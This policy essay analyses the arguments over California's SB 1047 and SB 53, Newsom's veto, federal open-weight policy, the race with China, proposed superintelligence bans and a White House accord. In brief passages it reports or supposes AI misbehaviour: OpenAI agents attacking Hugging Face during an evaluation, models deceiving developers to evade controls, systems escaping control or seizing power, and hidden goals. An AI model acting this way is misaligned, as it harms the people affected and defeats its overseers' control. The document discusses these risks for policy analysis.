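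Both sides exaggerated. Opponents claimed that developers would have to prove that nobody could misuse their models. Lovely's *Lies and deception* pointed out that the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than practical certainty. Wiener said in July that the state could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. But in August the bill's sponsors announced a change that would limit civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Even the final text allowed penalties for harm to property well short of a catastrophe.

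### Which arguments changed the bill

On 15 August 2024 Wiener accepted a long list of amendments to SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as responses to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers.

Wiener removed the penalty of perjury six weeks after calling the prison claim a scare tactic. Even a false claim can lead to a sensible amendment. Supporters gave up little by removing the clause, and their opponents could no longer use their most alarming story. Wiener also dropped a proposed new regulator, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The last change answered Andreessen Horowitz's fair complaint that the rule on fine-tuned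 models had no minimum cost.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. We can't tell how many votes the amendments changed. Arguments about particular clauses led to changes in those clauses, while the argument about China led to no obvious change in the text.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention prison, open source or China. He also rejected the claim that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He gave three main objections:

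- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The public could get a false sense of security.
- It ignored how people used a model. The same strict standards applied to basic functions and to high-risk ones.
- It was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

The first objection has some support in the bill's text. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so the bill could never have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train from scratch. Still, this is a reason to cover more models, and regulating the expensive ones would be worthwhile even if some dangerous models were missed. Newsom argued that regulating expensive models might lead people to overlook the cheaper ones. This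 is itself an argument about how a catastrophe could happen, and he gave no evidence for it.

The second objection is weaker. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability whether a hospital or a games company uses it. How people use a model matters more for harms such as discrimination, which SB 1047 didn't address.

Of Newsom's objections, the third was the one the bill's opponents had the best grounds for raising. Lofgren had written that the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis" because nobody yet had standard tests for the dangers it named. In a later letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats recommended controlling the physical tools for making weapons instead. Both Lofgren and Newsom used the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Whoever drafted the veto message may have taken the phrase from her letter,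 or both may have taken it from another source. Either way, the shared phrase doesn't show why Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom didn't say what evidence would have been enough, so a critic could have repeated the objection indefinitely. But Newsom did arrange for someone to examine the evidence.

### The expert report and SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a panel whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), published in June, summed up the panel's approach as "trust but verify". In a passage that Senator Wiener's office quoted, the panel said evidence had grown since its March draft that models add to weapons risks from novices and to concerns about loss of control.

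Wiener turned the panel's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers whose revenue is above $500 million a year |
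| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one for a model trained with $100 million of computing. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

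SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, risk from information that people could get elsewhere doesn't count.

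Fifty-one injuries are far from the global devastation that Bales and colleagues call catastrophic. But people can count injuries, whereas it was unclear how many casualties would have met SB 1047's standard of "mass casualties." A disadvantage of the words "single incident" is that they exclude harms that build up gradually, such as the accumulative risks Kasirzadeh describes.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of its assessments with each new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

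The law is easy to justify by the threshold formula. Most large developers already write the documents it requires them to publish, so the burden is small and even a small probability of catastrophe could be enough. But the law removes little risk directly, since a developer can describe a danger accurately and still release the model. Its main benefit is to provide evidence that legislators lacked in 2024 for the middle steps of catastrophe arguments.

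California's SB 53 may miss some incidents that are precursors to catastrophe. To satisfy opponents, the legislature limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, so the attack would probably count only under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was meant to test hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. SB 1047 would more clearly have required a report, because it covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

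SB 53 also casts doubt on Newsom's first two objections, because he signed it even though it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and doesn't distinguish basic uses from risky ones. The burden on developers and the evidence had both changed since his veto, so these probably mattered more to him than the size of the models.

People who fear a slippery slope can point to the legislature's statement that smaller developers may need "additional legislation". Volokh's cost-lowering slope is possible because a stricter law could use the reporting system the state now has. But Wiener's second bill was weaker than his first, so at least one step went in the other direction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and comparing the two states' later amendments would test the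 slippery-slope argument better than any prediction made now.

### Did either side's predictions come true?

The four professors predicted that the case for SB 1047 would look stronger by August 2025, and in part it did. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had added biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and the California panel had reported growing evidence. But Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices in their laboratory trial that summer. The episode supports step 2 of the supporters' argument, but it does not show that the veto did any harm, because the two companies added their safeguards without SB 1047.

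Wiener's warning about voluntary promises has held up better. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which is close to what he said would happen. Step 3 now has some support but is far from proven, because this is one promise by one company, and Anthropic has since withheld a model from the public. Nobody appears to have traced a mass-casualty attack to a frontier model, so the case for step 4 is unchanged.

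The opponents' predictions are harder to judge, because the law they feared never took effect. SB 53 has not visibly driven developers out of California, but it requires so little of them that we wouldn't expect it to.

China's progress is more informative. SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) that Xiaomi claimed the highest score for an open-weight model on one widely used index. The next two models in the comparison were also Chinese. This happened even though SB 1047 never became law. If Newsom had signed the bill, its opponents would almost certainly have blamed it, and many people would have believed them. The veto didn't preserve the American lead in open-weight models, though the lead might have disappeared sooner with the law in force.

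### The federal report on open weights

While California debated liability, the federal government considered whether to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report applied the marginal risk test and concluded that the government should not restrict open weights at that time, but should monitor the risks so that it could act later.

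The evidence was inconclusive, so the result depended on who had the burden of proof. NTIA required evidence of added risk before restricting anything, while Anthropic's policy for Claude Opus 4 required evidence that the risk was low enough before releasing the model without extra filters. Two careful organisations could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same inconclusive test. The difference is partly justified, because extra filters on one company's product are much less restrictive than a national limit on publishing.

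Lofgren cited the NTIA report as evidence against SB 1047. The report is evidence against restricting the open-weight models of 2024, but it is weaker evidence against requiring tests of larger future models, because testing is one way to do the monitoring that NTIA recommended.

Officials can't recall published weights, so monitoring works well only if danger increases gradually from one model to the next, so that they get a warning while the danger is still tolerable.

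Since then, federal policy has moved further towards openness. The Trump administration encouraged open-weight models in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), partly on the ground that they could become global standards and so had geostrategic value. Opponents of SB 1047 had used much the same reasoning when they said that restricting open weights would help China.

### The race with China

The argument that caution helps China appears in almost every dispute over AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's campaign website said SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that it would undermine America's global leadership. Written out, the argument has five steps:

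1. The restriction slows American developers substantially.
2. Chinese developers don't slow down as much.
3. They therefore overtake the Americans.
4. Being ahead gives China a large and lasting advantage.
5. That would be worse than the harm the restriction prevents.

The first step depends on the restriction. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. A law that slowed American work by 5% would use up 0.6 months of the lead each year, so the lead would last ten years. A complete halt would use it up in six months. The argument about China can therefore be a serious objection to a halt but a very weak one to a reporting requirement. Opponents of SB 1047 never estimated how much the bill would slow developers.

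Step 2 assumes that China wouldn't restrict its own developers. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues replied in 2024 that SB 1047 was less restrictive than China's existing rules. China has since added rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect in July 2026, according to the *South China Morning Post*. But most of China's AI rules govern products and content, and don't necessarily slow the training of frontier models.

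For step 3, opponents offered evidence that Chinese developers were catching up. They were, but a rival that is catching up without the restriction may overtake whether or not it is imposed. The rival's progress counts against the law only to the extent that the law would add to it. Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren also cited Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. That decision shows that regulation can affect where a company sells its products, but it is poor evidence that regulation makes a developer fall behind, because Meta kept developing the models.

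The fourth step is the least certain. In most technologies, a country that is six months ahead gains some sales. A lasting advantage would require something special about AI, such as systems that improve their successors so quickly that the follower never catches up. The strongest version of the race argument therefore relies on a premise that is also used in the catastrophe arguments it is meant to refute, that AI may soon become extremely powerful. If so, it also matters whether developers can control the AI, because being first is no advantage if they can't.

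The argument that regulation helps rival countries has had mixed results against state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium's supporters had said that a patchwork of rules would help China. In December Trump cited the race with America's adversaries as a reason for an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

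In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Later that month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", although his government had suspended Claude Fable 5 in June.

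Of Amodei's three measures, the race argument applies most strongly to coordination among American companies, which might slow them down. Outside evaluators would hardly slow anyone. Global cooperation is meant to make step 2 false, so anyone who uses the race argument against it has to claim that China would refuse or cheat.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither country promised to limit what its developers build.

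Governments agree to talks for many reasons. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that China would accept a verified limit on frontier training. A government willing to accept a limit might agree to talks 95% of the time, but an unwilling government might still agree 70% of the time, to gather information or look responsible. The announcement of talks should then raise the estimate from 20% to about 25%. An offer to let foreign inspectors count chips in a data centre would be much stronger evidence. The incident channel may be useful even if no limit follows, because it could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

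### Banning superintelligence

Some campaigners want a ban rather than a slower pace. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. In their book, Soares and Yudkowsky call for an international halt.

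The proposals for a ban rest on a short argument. Companies may soon build superintelligent systems, nobody knows how to control them, and an uncontrolled one could kill everyone or take power permanently. Since the loss would be irreversible, anyone who wants to build such a system should first have to show that it is safe. The risk of a fairly ordinary disaster was enough to justify SB 1047. A ban also depends on the later steps of Carlsmith's argument, which have the weakest evidence.

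One objection to banning superintelligence is that no test can show a system is superintelligent before someone builds it. The law would have to limit something else, probably computing power. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 would then apply even more strongly, because better methods might let developers build superintelligence while staying under the limit. A cautious government could set the limit very low, but that would also forbid a lot of harmless work.

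The conditions for lifting the ban may also be impossible to meet. Experts as far apart as LeCun and Yampolskiy are unlikely to agree soon, so a temporary ban could become permanent. Public support is a reason to regard a decision as legitimate, but it doesn't make a system safer. Supporters could help by naming specific results that would count toward lifting the ban, such as a method for detecting hidden goals that worked on systems where independent researchers had deliberately planted them.

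Manson's objection also applies, since a world without superintelligence might fail to stop some other catastrophe. Supporters of the restriction can partly answer that people have always lived without superintelligent AI, so we have a long record of the dangers of living without it and no record of living with it. That supports a somewhat lower estimate for q, the chance that the restriction itself leads to disaster. The record is less reassuring about dangers that AI has already increased, because most of it predates the increase.

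The race argument is strongest against a ban in one country, which would give up that country's lead and leave the danger in place elsewhere. Serious proposals are therefore international. The value of an international ban depends on whether governments can detect secret training, so supporters have to defend the claim that they can as carefully as the claim about extinction.

### The White House accord

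On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

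The accord seems to reflect two catastrophe arguments. Outside auditors make sense only if the companies' systems could do serious harm, and leaving the promises voluntary makes sense if binding rules would slow the country too much. Two weeks earlier, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so either he had come to take the risk of serious harm more seriously or he didn't consider the accord much of a guardrail.

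The obvious objection to the accord is that companies can abandon voluntary promises when competition increases, as Wiener argued in 2024. Anthropic's change of policy in February shows that this worry is realistic. Supporters can reply that the accord took effect at once, while a federal law might take years, and that breaking a promise made at the White House would at least embarrass a company. Their reply would be more convincing if the auditors could publish their findings.

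SB 1047 would have required an external auditor, and Andreessen Horowitz objected that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. The California legislature removed audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. A year later six of the largest companies voluntarily accepted an auditor by signing an accord. The cost of an audit can't have been prohibitive, at least for companies of that size, but the accord let them avoid a penalty for failing one. On 9 September OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, went further and called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). A national law might replace stricter state laws, so the request isn't necessarily against the company's interests.

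### Arguments that changed something

Good evidence that an argument influenced regulation would be a change in a text that directly answers the argument, or an official document that gives it as a reason. The table applies this standard because prominence alone doesn't show influence.

| Argument | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Founders could go to jail | Changed SB 1047 | Wiener removed the perjury clause, and a sponsor described the amendments as answers to such concerns |
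| Fine-tuning rules would hurt open-source developers | Changed SB 1047 | The $10 million exemption |
| The evidence is too thin for a strict law | Contributed to the veto | Newsom gave it as a reason, then convened the panel |
| AI could enable weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | Shaped SB 53 | The legislature's findings and its definition of catastrophic risk |
| Regulation helps China | Failed in the Senate in 2025, then shaped federal policy | The 99–1 vote, the executive order |
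| Superintelligence would be uncontrollable | Mostly voiced | No ban in any of the laws described here |

Politicians don't always state their real reasons for a decision. Newsom may have worried about China or campaign donors without saying so, and some senators who voted against the moratorium cared more about states' rights or child safety than about catastrophe.

The arguments that changed SB 1047 were about particular clauses. Wiener could answer the claim about prison by deleting a sentence, and anyone could check that it was gone. He couldn't answer the claim that China would win that way, because no amendment would have made it false. Opponents could repeat it about SB 1047 and any bill that replaced it.
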